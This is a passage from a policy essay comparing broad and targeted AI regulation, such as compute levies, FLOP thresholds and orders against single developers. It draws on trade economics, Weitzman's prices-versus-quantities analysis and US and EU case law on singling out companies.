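BIS published a criterion of this kind for chips in November 2026. A company needs a licence to supply certain advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. The rule is at level three, but BIS can still notify individual companies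 that they need a licence even if they don't meet the test.

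## How breadth changes what an instrument achieves and costs

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic stopped two models quickly but placed a heavy burden on bystanders. A tax on data-centre electricity would cost each payer a little and would not stop any particular model. To compare such instruments, you need to know how much harm each prevents and how much harmless activity it burdens. Economists studying trade worked out a rule for making this comparison in the 1960s.

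### The targeting principle

Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami introduced the targeting principle in a 1963 article on tariffs. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* summarises the principle as advice to fix a problem at its source. According to Panagariya (2006), the article showed that a small open economy with distorted markets should correct the distortion directly, which refuted the belief, held by many economists at the time, that such a country might gain by closing itself to trade.

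In *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati, 1969), each kind of distortion has its own remedy. The government should tax production if an industry's production harms other people, and tax consumption if the harm comes from consumption. A tariff is the best remedy only when the distortion is in trade itself, as when a country is large enough to influence world prices. Bhagwati also finds that if a government wants to limit something for its own sake, the most efficient way is to act on it directly. A government that has decided to reduce the number of very large training runs should therefore restrict the runs rather than tax electricity to discourage them.

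Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, compare using a tariff for a domestic problem to "acupuncture with a fork". Suppose that making electric cars has benefits for other industries. A tariff on imported cars increases domestic production, but it also raises the price, so some people don't buy a car they would have valued at more than its cost. A production subsidy helps the factories without that side effect. (Costinot and Werning count Avinash Dixit's *Tax policy in open economies* (1985) among the modern treatments of these ideas.)

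The same reasoning applies outside trade. *The Principle of Targeting in Energy and Environmental Policy*, published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that many environmental rules target a proxy for the real problem and so restrict harmless choices. A compute levy meant to prevent dangerous models has this fault because it charges for all computing.

Acting at the source of a harm is different from covering few people, however. A carbon tax acts at the source of carbon emissions and covers everyone who emits carbon. A ban on social scoring also covers everyone, and it forbids exactly the practice that worries lawmakers. The letter to Anthropic covered one company but didn't act on the reported weakness itself. The targeting principle therefore favours instruments that fit the harm well, whether they cover many people or few.

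### When a government can't reach the source

Regulators can't tax only the dangerous training runs, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are dangerous. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), describes a similar difficulty with open-pit mines that pollute nearby streams. Officials can hardly measure the pollution that seeps into the ground, but they can easily check whether a mine has installed a particular anti-pollution technology.

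Costinot and Werning give a formula for taxing a stand-in. They derive it for tariffs, but they treat trade as one technology among others, so the logic carries over to a levy on training runs:

tax per unit = social harm × (change in harmful activity ÷ change in taxed activity)

If 10 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous and each dangerous one does $100 million of harm, cancelling 100 runs at random prevents one dangerous run on average. The right uniform tax is therefore $100 million × 1/100, or $1 million per run. A perfectly targeted tax would charge the 10 dangerous runs $100 million each and the other 990 nothing.

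The formula uses only the harm that developers don't already pay for. If a liability law made them pay $80 million for each dangerous run, the levy would fall to $20 million × 1/100, or $0.2 million. If the law made them pay the full $100 million, there would be no reason for a corrective levy.

Relocation also lowers the right rate. Suppose that 60 of the 100 cancelled runs move abroad and are as dangerous there as before. The levy then prevents only 0.4 dangerous runs per 100 cancelled, and the right rate falls from $1 million to $0.4 million. If the runs that moved became twice as likely to be dangerous because the foreign developers were less careful, they would include 1.2 dangerous runs. The levy would then increase the total danger, and the formula would give a subsidy of $0.2 million per run.

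Sometimes the harm comes from abroad. Costinot and Werning argue that tariffs are a targeted way to reduce foreign carbon emissions, since a country can't tax those emissions directly. Export controls on chips have a similar justification. But a tariff is unlikely to change what foreign producers do unless it affects world prices. By analogy, a chip restriction achieves little if foreign developers can buy comparable chips elsewhere at the same price.

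Even when a government is justified in taxing a proxy for its real target, the tax may have to be very small. Costinot and Werning estimated what tariff on Chinese goods would best complement American income taxes in reducing inequality, given that the government can't set a separate tax for every kind of worker. They arrived at 0.07%, because large changes in imports had only modest effects on relative wages. Similarly, even if some levy on compute would reduce danger, a high one might not be worthwhile.

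### What it costs to cover 1,000 runs

In the invented example of 1,000 runs, the levy covers every run, the threshold covers 40 runs and misses 2 dangerous ones, and the order covers 3 runs and misses 7 dangerous ones. Suppose now that each covered run costs society $2 million, and that each missed dangerous run does harm worth *H*. If coverage always prevents the harm, the total costs in millions of dollars are:

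- levy: 2,000
- threshold: 80 + 2*H*
- order: 6 + 7*H*

The levy is cheaper than the threshold only when *H* exceeds $960 million, and the threshold is cheaper than the order when *H* exceeds $14.8 million. *H* is an average over all dangerous runs. If one dangerous model in ten caused $1 billion of damage and the rest caused none, *H* would be $100 million and the threshold would be the cheapest of the three.

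These figures are favorable to the levy, since a developer can pay it and carry on. If the levy prevents only a tenth of the harm, its total cost is 2,000 + 9*H*. It is then worse than both other instruments at every value of *H*, because it costs more and leaves more harm. It is still worse than both if the cost per run falls to $0.1 million, for a total of 100 + 9*H*. The table gives totals in millions of dollars, with this weaker and cheaper levy in the last column.

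| *H* | No instrument | Levy that always works | Threshold | Order | Weak levy at $0.1 million per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 76 | 190 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 280 | 706 | 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 7,006 | 9,100 |

The weak levy is better than nothing when *H* is above $100 million. It falls short because it is weak, not because it is broad. A security requirement that cost every developer $0.1 million per run and prevented 90% of the harm would have a total cost of 100 + *H*, and would beat the threshold once *H* passed $20 million. But when *H* is very large, a broad instrument beats the threshold only if it prevents more than 80% of the harm, which is the share the threshold prevents.

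The tests required by the threshold may also prevent less harm than the example assumes. If they prevent only half the harm from the runs they cover, the threshold's total becomes 80 + 6*H*, and it beats the order only when *H* exceeds $74 million.

### Tax revenue and social cost

The $2 million per run is a real cost to society if developers spend it on testing, because the engineers who run the tests could have done other work. If developers pay it as a tax, most of it is a transfer from them to the public. The social cost is then the worthwhile activity that the tax discourages, plus the expense of collecting the tax.

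Suppose a levy of $2 million per run, the weak levy in the table, leads developers to cancel 100 of the 1,000 runs. The government collects $1.8 billion from the other 900. Each cancelled run would have earned its developer between nothing and $2 million more than it cost, or about $1 million on average. The loss is therefore about $100 million, or $0.1 million for each of the original 1,000 runs. If developers cancel runs without regard to danger, the 100 will include on average one of the 10 dangerous runs.

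Costinot and Werning treat a transfer as neutral only if a dollar is worth as much to the government as to the person who pays it. If the levy's revenue replaced other taxes that cost the economy 20 cents for each dollar raised, the switch would save $360 million, well above the $100 million loss. The levy would then be worthwhile for its revenue alone, although the threshold would still prevent eight times as much harm.

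Broad taxes can also be cheap to comply with. Faivre and Cen note that companies already know how to file tax returns, so even a small company can often handle a new tax without hiring a compliance team.

### How much time a levy buys

A levy could also be useful if it delayed every developer for long enough. A simple estimate assumes that developers keep their budgets unchanged and that buyers bear the whole levy. At a rate *t*, a budget then buys 1/(1 + *t*) as much computing as before. If the amount developers can afford otherwise grows by a factor *g* each year, they catch up after:

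delay in years = ln(1 + *t*) ÷ ln(*g*)

At *g* = 5, a 20% levy causes a delay of about 1.4 months, and a 100% levy causes a delay of about 5 months. The value of *g* is an illustrative assumption, and slower growth would make the delays longer.

| Yearly growth in affordable computing | Delay from a 20% levy | Delay from a 100% levy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 2.0 months | 7.6 months |
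| 5 times | 1.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 months | 3.6 months |

A levy on computing at a constant rate sets developers back by a fixed number of months. To slow growth in computing use from fivefold to fourfold a year, the government would have to raise the price of computing by another 25% every year. The levy would be 25% in the first year, 56% in the second and 95% in the third, by which time developers would be about five months behind.

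The delay depends heavily on the assumption about budgets. Companies in a close race might raise their spending by 20% to match a 20% levy, and the delay would disappear. If the levy instead made investors cautious and budgets fell by 10%, the delay would be 2.1 months. Over a longer period, a high levy might discourage the construction of chip factories, which would lower *g*, so the delay would keep growing.

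Chip makers might also absorb part of the levy by cutting their prices. If they absorbed half of a 20% levy, the delay would be 0.7 months. Costinot and Werning report that in two studies of the US-China trade war, American buyers bore nearly all of the tariffs. But a chip company with a high profit margin has more room to cut its prices than most exporters do.

Developers also need less computing over time to reach a given ability. At the rate cited in *Certified Safe*, a halving every eight months, better methods multiply the effect of computing by about 2.8 each year. Computing itself grows fivefold a year, so effective computing grows fourteenfold. A 20% levy then delays models from reaching a given ability by about 0.8 months, and a 100% levy by about 3.1 months.

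A small levy would gain little time under any of these variations. Salinas's electricity tax would add about 2% to the cost of a chip over five years, which at *g* = 5 means a delay of less than five days. A government that wants a delay of years would need very high rates or a different instrument.

### Prices and quantities

A levy sets a price, while a cap or quota sets a quantity. Either kind of instrument can be general or targeted. For example, a cap could cover every data centre in a country, and a levy could apply to only three companies.

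Weitzman's 1974 paper is the standard analysis of this choice. Suppose the government wants developers to give up some large-scale training. It can order a certain reduction, or it can charge a price and let developers decide how much to give up. If it knew the costs and benefits exactly, it could get the same result either way. When it is unsure of the costs, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately:

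Δ ≈ σ²*B*″ ÷ (2*C*″²) + σ² ÷ (2*C*″)

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of reduction. *C*″ is how fast that cost rises as developers give up more training. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each further unit helps less. Δ favours the price if it is positive and the quantity if it is negative. Its sign depends only on whether the cost or the benefit of one more unit changes faster.

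Suppose the government aims for a reduction of 5 units, where it expects one more unit to cost $10 million and bring $10 million of benefit. That cost turns out to be $2 million higher or lower than expected, with equal probability, so σ² is 4.

| | Benefit changes slowly | Benefit changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| *C*″ | 2 | 1 |
| *B*″ | −1 | −3 |
| Δ | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | −6 + 2 = −4 |
| Better instrument | Price | Quantity |
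| Ideal reduction if the cost is high | 4.33 units | 4.5 units |
| Reduction under a price of $10 million | 4 units | 3 units |
| Reduction under a quota | 5 units | 5 units |

When the benefit changes slowly, a price comes closer to the ideal because developers sensibly do less when the cost is high, but when the benefit changes quickly, they cut back too much. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering the flights may waste money, but offering a price for them and getting too few would be a disaster.

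A cap therefore suits a danger that jumps once training passes a certain scale, and a price suits harms that add up evenly, as strain on an electricity grid might for a while. Nobody has measured these slopes for AI. Weitzman thinks uncertainty about the slopes is a reason to be cautious about prices, because prices can go badly wrong more often than quantity controls can.

Weitzman also considers what happens when costs and benefits move together. The most dangerous training runs may also be the most profitable, so giving them up would cost the most when it matters most. In the first case in the table, if the benefit of reduction is $1 million higher when the cost is $2 million higher, and $1 million lower when the cost is $2 million lower, Δ falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the quota becomes the better instrument.

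In this analysis, a broader instrument is one that covers more companies. A single price leads companies with low costs to do more of the reduction, whereas separate quotas don't. This advantage grows with the number of companies, provided their costs vary independently. In the second case in the table, Δ is −4 for one company, zero for three and 1.4 for ten. If the ten companies' costs were perfectly correlated, perhaps because they all depended on the same chips, Δ would stay at −4. The case for using a price is therefore somewhat stronger for a broad instrument than for a narrow one, although tradable quotas would provide much of the same benefit.

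In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that the same rule about slopes holds for each of several governments that affect one another, if their uncertainties are independent.

The analysis treats every unit of reduction as equally valuable. This is a serious limitation for AI because a price on all training removes the least profitable runs first, and these may be the least dangerous.

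### Uniform taxes and limits on particular sectors

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology, such as generative AI, that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. Some of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come, so the best plan is to adopt gradually and let the least risky sectors go first.

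Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if one is coming, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%. The harm in an affected sector is between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage.

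Companies adopt AI too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

A separate tax on each sector would correct both problems. As a share of a sector's output, the right tax before any disaster is:

chance of a disaster in the coming year × chance of being unable to switch back × ignored harm ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of the new technology)

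Ignored harm is the harm that companies in the sector don't bear themselves, measured as a multiple of the sector's output. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2.6%, a sector that ignores harm equal to its whole output should pay 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.014, or about 36% of its output. A sector that ignores a tenth as much harm should pay 3.6%. The result is extremely sensitive to the growth forecast: if growth is 3.8%, the first sector should pay 250% of its output instead of 36%.

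A uniform tax delays adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Suppose hospitals would cause harm of 2 and bear 1.5 of it themselves, while social media companies would cause harm of 5 and bear only 1. Social media companies have less to lose, so they adopt first whatever the tax rate, even though hospitals should adopt first because they would cause less harm. A uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors that do the most harm also bear the most harm themselves.

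Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a policy that lets sectors with low potential harm adopt AI freely and bars the others until a set date. They call it a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a trial under lighter rules. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation if companies in every sector bear less than the full harm they cause, and they find that adding a uniform tax is better still. A uniform tax on AI use is at level two on the scale and a ban for certain sectors at level three, so the model provides a reason for narrower rules apart from their cost.

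Several assumptions limit what this implies for AI policy. One is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. If the evidence came only from use, regulators could end a ban on using the technology in risky sectors knowing little more than when it began. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this might justify limited experiments.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so sector limits never slow the development of AI. Such limits also wouldn't help against an AI system that was dangerous inside its developer's own data centre. Regulators need to know roughly which sectors could do the most harm. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this realistic and compare it to the EU's list of high-risk uses.

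### Slowing safety work and useful applications

Critics argue that broad instruments also slow AI safety research. Safety researchers run experiments on the same chips as everyone else, so a compute levy makes their work more expensive too. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of slowing: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. A levy on all computing slows AI progress in general, while more targeted instruments can do the other two.

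Suppose a dangerous model is 6 years away and the safety research needed to control it will take 8 years. If an instrument halves the pace of work on both, the model arrives after 12 years and the research takes 16, so the gap grows from 2 years to 4. If the instrument halves only the pace of work on the dangerous model, the research is ready 4 years before the model arrives. If it also slows safety research by 20%, the research takes 10 years and is still ready in time. If it slows safety research by one third, the research takes 12 years and finishes just as the model arrives.

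A broad levy could pass this test if safety research used relatively little computing. Some of it does, such as theoretical work, but other safety research involves testing the largest models. Legislatures and courts don't need chips, so even a uniform slowdown of AI research would give them more time to prepare. The government could also exempt safety research, but someone would have to decide which projects qualified, and work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product.

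Grace lists a related objection, that safety work is best done just before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers will then have similar systems to study. On this view, a delay now helps much less than the same delay later. That favours a trigger that applies only to the most advanced models over a permanent low levy, which mostly affects models that pose little danger. But it relies on someone recognising when dangerous AI is close.

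The harm to useful applications can also be large. Grace reports that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She cites the ban as evidence that societies often hold back valuable technologies, in reply to people who think slowing AI is impossible. If a vaccine would have worked, the ban may also have led to preventable deaths.

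If AI's useful applications were worth $200 billion a year, a delay of 1.4 months would cost about $23 billion. To be justified, the delay would have to lower the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about 0.23 percentage points. An equal delay for only a class of models that provided 5% of the benefits would cost about $1.1 billion and would have to lower the probability by about 0.011 points. Selective slowing can therefore be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk, provided the dangerous models are in that class. If advanced AI would also reduce other threats to humanity, as some people expect, any delay would cost more.

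Grace suspects that people concerned about AI risk often dismiss a slowdown as worthless because it can't last forever or stop every dangerous project. Her objection is fair, but a delay can still be too short to matter, since five days is of little use to a researcher who needs two more years.

Grace describes an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that pressure to slow down falls mostly on the friendliest and most careful AI companies, which lets reckless ones get ahead. A narrow instrument, such as an order against one developer, can have this effect even if that developer's model is dangerous, because its rivals keep working. A rule for every developer above a threshold slows them together, at least within one country. The rule doesn't need to cover companies that have never trained a large model to have this benefit.

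## Whether general or targeted rules are more legitimate

A rule is legitimate to the extent that those who must obey it have good reason to accept it, even if they would have preferred another. An instrument can prevent a lot of harm at low cost and still treat a company unfairly. If officials order one developer to withdraw a dangerous model, its staff may suspect that the government picked a company it disliked.

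### The case for general rules

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made generality the first of his eight requirements of law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He meant only that there must be rules, because a ruler who decides every case separately, without announcing any rule, gives people nothing to follow. He treated the objection to naming people in statutes as a separate matter of fairness. A published criterion for dangerous models would therefore satisfy his requirement even if it covered only one company, while a series of unexplained orders would not.

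In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek argued that lawmakers should write rules without regard to the particular people they would affect, and should live under the same rules themselves. Legislators who have to obey a law have a reason not to make it needlessly harsh. Hayek accepted that some laws must apply only to certain groups, but he wanted people both inside and outside the group to recognise the distinction as justified.

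*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows Hayek's distinction between an order built on processes and one built on goals. Under its plan, the government would authorise competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. No official would choose which developers to cover, but a reckless developer could decline to join.

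James Buchanan and Roger Congleton were more worried about majorities than about officials. In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), they argued that a majority will exploit a minority if it can write rules that treat the two differently. Suppose three equal groups of voters consider a project that costs $90 million and brings each group $20 million of benefits.

| Who pays | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
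|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$30 million |
| Only group C | +$20 million | +$20 million | −$70 million | −$30 million |

The project wastes $30 million no matter who pays for it. All three groups vote against it if everyone has to pay the same, but A and B vote for it if they can make C pay the whole cost.

General wording doesn't guarantee this protection. A legislator who votes for a duty to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't expect to train one, and neither do most voters. Hungary's 2014 tax on advertising revenue named no company, but it initially took 50% of sales from the biggest networks. According to IFC Review's *Poland and Hungary win at EU court on taxes* (2021), critics saw it as an attack on RTL Klub, the country's most-watched commercial broadcaster.

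For laws that use a threshold to decide which companies they cover, Hayek's condition that those inside and outside the group both accept the distinction is a better test than checking whether the law names anyone. Companies rarely agree that an expensive rule should apply to them, so holding a vote among them would not help. But a legislature can at least justify the threshold with a reason that a covered company could check, such as evidence that larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models.

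### The case for targeted rules

Equal treatment can also be unfair. If group C had caused the damage that the $90 million project was meant to repair, an equal tax would make A and B pay $60 million toward repairing it. Similarly, a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus has no responsibility for a developer's poor security. The case for targeted rules is that burdens should fall on those who create a risk, and should be no wider than needed.

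Ball applies this reasoning to the most advanced AI. New and potentially catastrophic abilities are likely to appear in these systems first, when society is least prepared for them. Only a few companies build such systems, so a government could supervise them without a huge increase in staff. Ball doubts that a regime covering all AI is possible at present, because the technology has many uses and spreads quickly to small developers whom the state can hardly observe.

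But somebody has to decide who creates the risk, and that person can be mistaken or biased. An unreasonable tax on every household will anger many voters, while an unreasonable order against one company may anger only its staff, investors and customers, so officials risk less by issuing the order.

The argument from risk justifies a rule for a single company only when that company's risk is different from that of other companies or much more urgent. If nine companies sell equally dangerous models, the argument supports regulating all nine, not just one. In most cases, it therefore supports a criterion at level three rather than a named target at level five.

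### Who receives a hearing

American law allows both broad and narrow measures, but generally gives people more procedural protection when a decision depends on facts about them individually. Two disputes over property taxes in Denver established this distinction.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street and divided the cost among their plots. The Supreme Court held that the owners were entitled to argue against the charge at a hearing and, if necessary, present evidence, rather than only submit written complaints.

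*Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) concerned an order that, as Justice Holmes described it, increased the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. One owner wanted a hearing before the order took effect, and the Court refused. According to Hall Approved's summary of the case, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in adopting a rule that applies to more than a few people. Holmes thought that citizens' power over those who make the rules would have to protect them instead.

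An agency that sets a general FLOP threshold for AI acts much like the Denver tax board. When it decides whether one company's run exceeded the threshold, it acts more like the city did when it divided the paving bill, because the answer depends on that company's records. On the scale, the constitutional right to a hearing mostly begins at level four.

A threshold that only three companies meet is harder to classify. It doesn't depend on individual facts, but the affected group is small and has few votes. The companies may have many lobbyists, though, so the political power Holmes relied on could still give them some protection. A legislature can enact such a threshold without a hearing. If an agency adopted it, the ordinary procedures for federal regulations would usually let the companies comment in writing, which would give them some of the benefits of a hearing.

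### Laws that name one company

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. Tatel (2018) explains in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that in Britain the term meant acts of Parliament that sentenced named people to death. American courts also apply the ban to lesser punishments, such as confiscating property or excluding people from a profession. The federal appeals court that heard Kaspersky's case has assumed, without deciding, that the ban also protects companies, and another federal appeals court has held that it does.

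A law can violate the ban without containing a name. The Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to serve as officers of a labour union, for example. But singling people out isn't enough to make a law a bill of attainder. The law must also punish them, and courts consider three things to decide whether it does:

- whether the burden resembles punishments that legislatures imposed in the past;
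- whether the law, given the kind and severity of the burden, reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment;
- whether the legislative record shows an intention to punish.

The law's purpose usually matters most. A poor fit between the burden and the stated purpose counts against the government, though the fit needn't be perfect. Judges compare the law with milder alternatives, such as one that expires after a few years or lets the target escape the burden by correcting the problem. They also check whether the law leaves out others who pose the same danger. The court that heard Kaspersky's case had earlier struck down a law that stopped one father from visiting his daughter without her consent (*Foretich v. United States*), partly because only an intention to punish explained the law's narrow focus.

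In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. Officials had warned that Russia could use the company's antivirus software to enter government computers. Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help, and antivirus software has unusually wide access to the computers it protects. When Kaspersky challenged the ban in court, the government conceded that the law singled out the company, so the court had to decide whether the law punished it.

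Kaspersky suggested that Congress could instead have set an end date, required the company to leave Russia, or left officials to exclude it through the normal procurement process. Tatel answered that the normal process would have stopped only new contracts and left the existing software in place. He found the other suggestions either less effective or hardly less burdensome. Other cybersecurity companies also operated in Russia, but Congress had evidence that Kaspersky's ties were different in degree and kind. The court therefore accepted the company as "a legitimate class of one", a phrase from a 1977 case about President Nixon's papers, and unanimously upheld the ban.

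The TikTok law of 2024 imposed a much heavier burden, making it illegal for American companies to distribute or maintain TikTok unless the app's US operation was separated from Chinese control. The law named TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, but also contained a general procedure for other apps. The president could use this procedure against an app with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controlled the company behind the app and the app posed a significant threat to national security. In a petition posted by the law firm DWT (2024), TikTok objected that Congress had created "one set of rules for one named platform" and another for everyone else.

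The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this objection. It held that Congress may single out a company if doing so furthers an appropriate government interest, and that naming TikTok allowed quick action against an immediate threat. The court contrasted the law with one from a 1988 case that targeted one media owner "with the precision of a laser beam" but had only a strained connection to its supposed purpose. It also noted that TikTok had in some ways received more process than the general procedure offered. Officials had negotiated with TikTok at length, whereas another company might get only a public notice and a report to Congress.

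TikTok's attainder claim failed because the law required a sale and didn't confiscate anything. The company could return to the American market whenever it completed an acceptable sale, even after the deadline. The D.C. Circuit also rejected complaints that the law covered too much, because it included ByteDance's video-editing app CapCut, and that it covered too little. Free Press' *The U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Legitimate Free-Speech Concerns* makes the second complaint, arguing that action against TikTok does nothing about similar data collection by most other websites and apps. The court answered this complaint by saying that Congress may start with its most pressing concern.

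The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on a narrower basis. It had told the parties to focus on freedom of speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, so it did not rule on attainder or a general right to equal treatment. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) accepts different treatment because TikTok had special characteristics, namely that a foreign adversary could use its control over the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding. A law against an American AI developer could not be justified by a foreign adversary's control, the feature on which the justices relied most.

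The Kaspersky and TikTok laws survived court challenges largely because they addressed a future security risk that Congress could connect to the particular company. Both laws let the company keep operating, since Kaspersky could still sell to everyone except the federal government and TikTok could change owners. Each law's broader provision for similar threats also helped, although the D.C. Circuit said that Congress could have dealt with TikTok alone.

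The judges deferred heavily to the government on national security, which makes these rulings weaker evidence that the laws were fair. The government admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The D.C. Circuit still accepted the government's prediction that China might do so, citing ByteDance's conduct in other countries. An AI company that sued over a law based on similar predictions would have trouble disproving them.

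### Individual concern and proportionality in the EU

In the EU, how general a measure is affects who can challenge it directly. A company can ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it. Anyone else traditionally had to show "individual concern", which the Court of Justice defined in *Plaumann* (1963), when a Hamburg fruit importer tried to challenge a decision about the duty on clementines. Under the test, reproduced by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, the importer needed "attributes which are peculiar" to it, or circumstances that set it apart as clearly as if the decision had been addressed to it. The importer failed because anyone could start importing clementines.

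The result is different if the group is closed. Another judgment in the CVCE archive concerned importers who had applied for licences on October 1, 1963. Their number and identity were already fixed when the Commission acted, so the decision concerned them individually. An AI rule limited to companies that had released a large model before it took effect would create a similar closed group, but a threshold that future developers could cross would not. If the Commission designated a single model as posing systemic risk, its developer could sue as the recipient of the decision.

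Under this test, there may be no one who can challenge a broad measure directly. Labus (2026) notes that the court used it to dismiss two prominent climate cases. The Lisbon Treaty relaxed the test for regulatory acts that need no implementing measures (Kucko, 2017), and companies can also ask a national court to refer a question to the Court of Justice. But a developer covered by a general EU statute usually has a less direct route to court than one that receives an order.

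Proportionality concerns the content of an EU measure, which must be capable of achieving its aim and go no further than necessary. Courts often add that the burden mustn't be excessive compared with the aim. In the invented example of 1,000 training runs, an order covering 3 runs caught 3 of the 10 dangerous ones, while a threshold covering 40 runs caught 8. The order is narrower but less effective, so it wouldn't make the threshold unnecessary. If a better threshold covered 25 runs and still caught the same 8, the government would struggle to defend the wider one.

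### Taxes that fall on a few large companies

The Court of Justice has been tolerant of taxes that are general in law but concentrated in practice. Hungary's special tax on shops, in force from 2010, had four rates. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tesco-Global Áruházak Zrt. v Nemzeti Adó- és Vámhivatal Fellebbviteli Igazgatósága* (2020), they were:

| Part of yearly turnover, in forints | Rate |
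|---|---|
| Up to 500 million | 0% |
| 500 million to 30 billion | 0.1% |
| 30 billion to 100 billion | 0.4% |
| Above 100 billion | 2.5% |

A retailer with sales of 30 billion forints would pay 29.5 million in tax, or about 0.1%. One with sales of 200 billion would pay about 2.81 billion, or 1.4%. That is 95 times as much tax on less than seven times the sales. If the same 200 billion were split equally among 100 separately owned franchise shops, they would together pay only 150 million. Tesco complained that the companies in the lower bands were all Hungarian-owned and operated within franchise systems, while those in the top band were, with one exception, linked to companies based in other member states.

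Tesco and Vodafone lost their cases in 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The special taxes levied in Hungary on the turnover of telecommunications operators* (2020) reports that the judges considered turnover a neutral criterion and a relevant sign of ability to pay. Foreign-owned companies paid most of the tax because they had the largest sales, which the judges attributed to the market rather than discrimination. This reasoning is close to comparing the effective number of payers with the effective number of buyers, except that the court also accepted steeply rising rates, which concentrate a tax more than the market alone would.

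These judgments concerned companies' freedom to establish themselves in other member states. Tesco and Vodafone had also argued that the lighter treatment of small companies was illegal state aid, but the court ruled that they couldn't avoid their own tax bills on that ground. It decided the state-aid question in 2021, in cases about a Polish retail tax and Hungary's advertising tax.

State-aid law forbids governments to give certain companies a selective advantage. For a tax, the European Commission must first identify the normal system, then show that the measure departs from it by treating comparable companies differently without a justification that follows from the system itself. The Commission had argued that the low rates on small companies in Polish and Hungarian taxes were such a departure. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish tax on the retail sector and the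 Hungarian tax* (2021) explains that this argument failed because rising rates were part of the normal system and the Commission hadn't shown that the governments had designed the taxes in a "manifestly discriminatory" way.

In *Taxes on retail turnover a short-sighted attack on innovation*, the trade body EuroCommerce accepted the judgment but still criticised governments for imposing turnover taxes with "a clear discriminatory impact". A tax can be lawful and still unfair. The court's approach mainly stops governments from making their purpose too obvious, so it gives little protection to a company targeted by a skilful drafter.

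### Four AI instruments compared

These theories and legal tests give different results for a token tax, a duty on companies above a revenue threshold, a ban above a FLOP limit and an order against one company.

| Instrument | Would lawmakers and most voters bear it? | Does the burden follow the risk? | Most likely legal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Yes, if it covers consumers | Only loosely | A company's token count, or a selective exemption |
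| Duty above a revenue threshold | No | Partly | Whether the threshold has a reason apart from the companies it catches |
| Ban above a FLOP limit | No | Better, if the limit is well chosen | Whether a milder rule would work as well |
| Named order | No | Very well or very badly | The evidence, the official's authority and the right to a hearing |

The token tax comes closest to Hayek's ideal because legislators who use chatbots would pay it along with their voters, at least if it applied to final consumption. It does little to make dangerous developers bear the cost of their risks, but this is a minor fault if the tax is meant to raise revenue. A company could expect an individual hearing if it disputed its bill, but it couldn't demand one before Congress adopted the tax. EU state aid law would probably allow rates that rose with turnover, but it might well prohibit an exemption for one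 favoured developer.

The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, which may cover only five to eight companies, is easiest to defend for costly duties such as audits. Revenue indicates that a company can pay for an audit, just as turnover indicated ability to pay in Hungary. Revenue is a poor indicator of danger, so the rule is fairer because the states combine it with a FLOP test. The exact number also matters, because if a legislature set the threshold at $4.9 billion when one company earned $5 billion and its nearest rival $4.8 billion, people would reasonably suspect that it had written the rule for that company.

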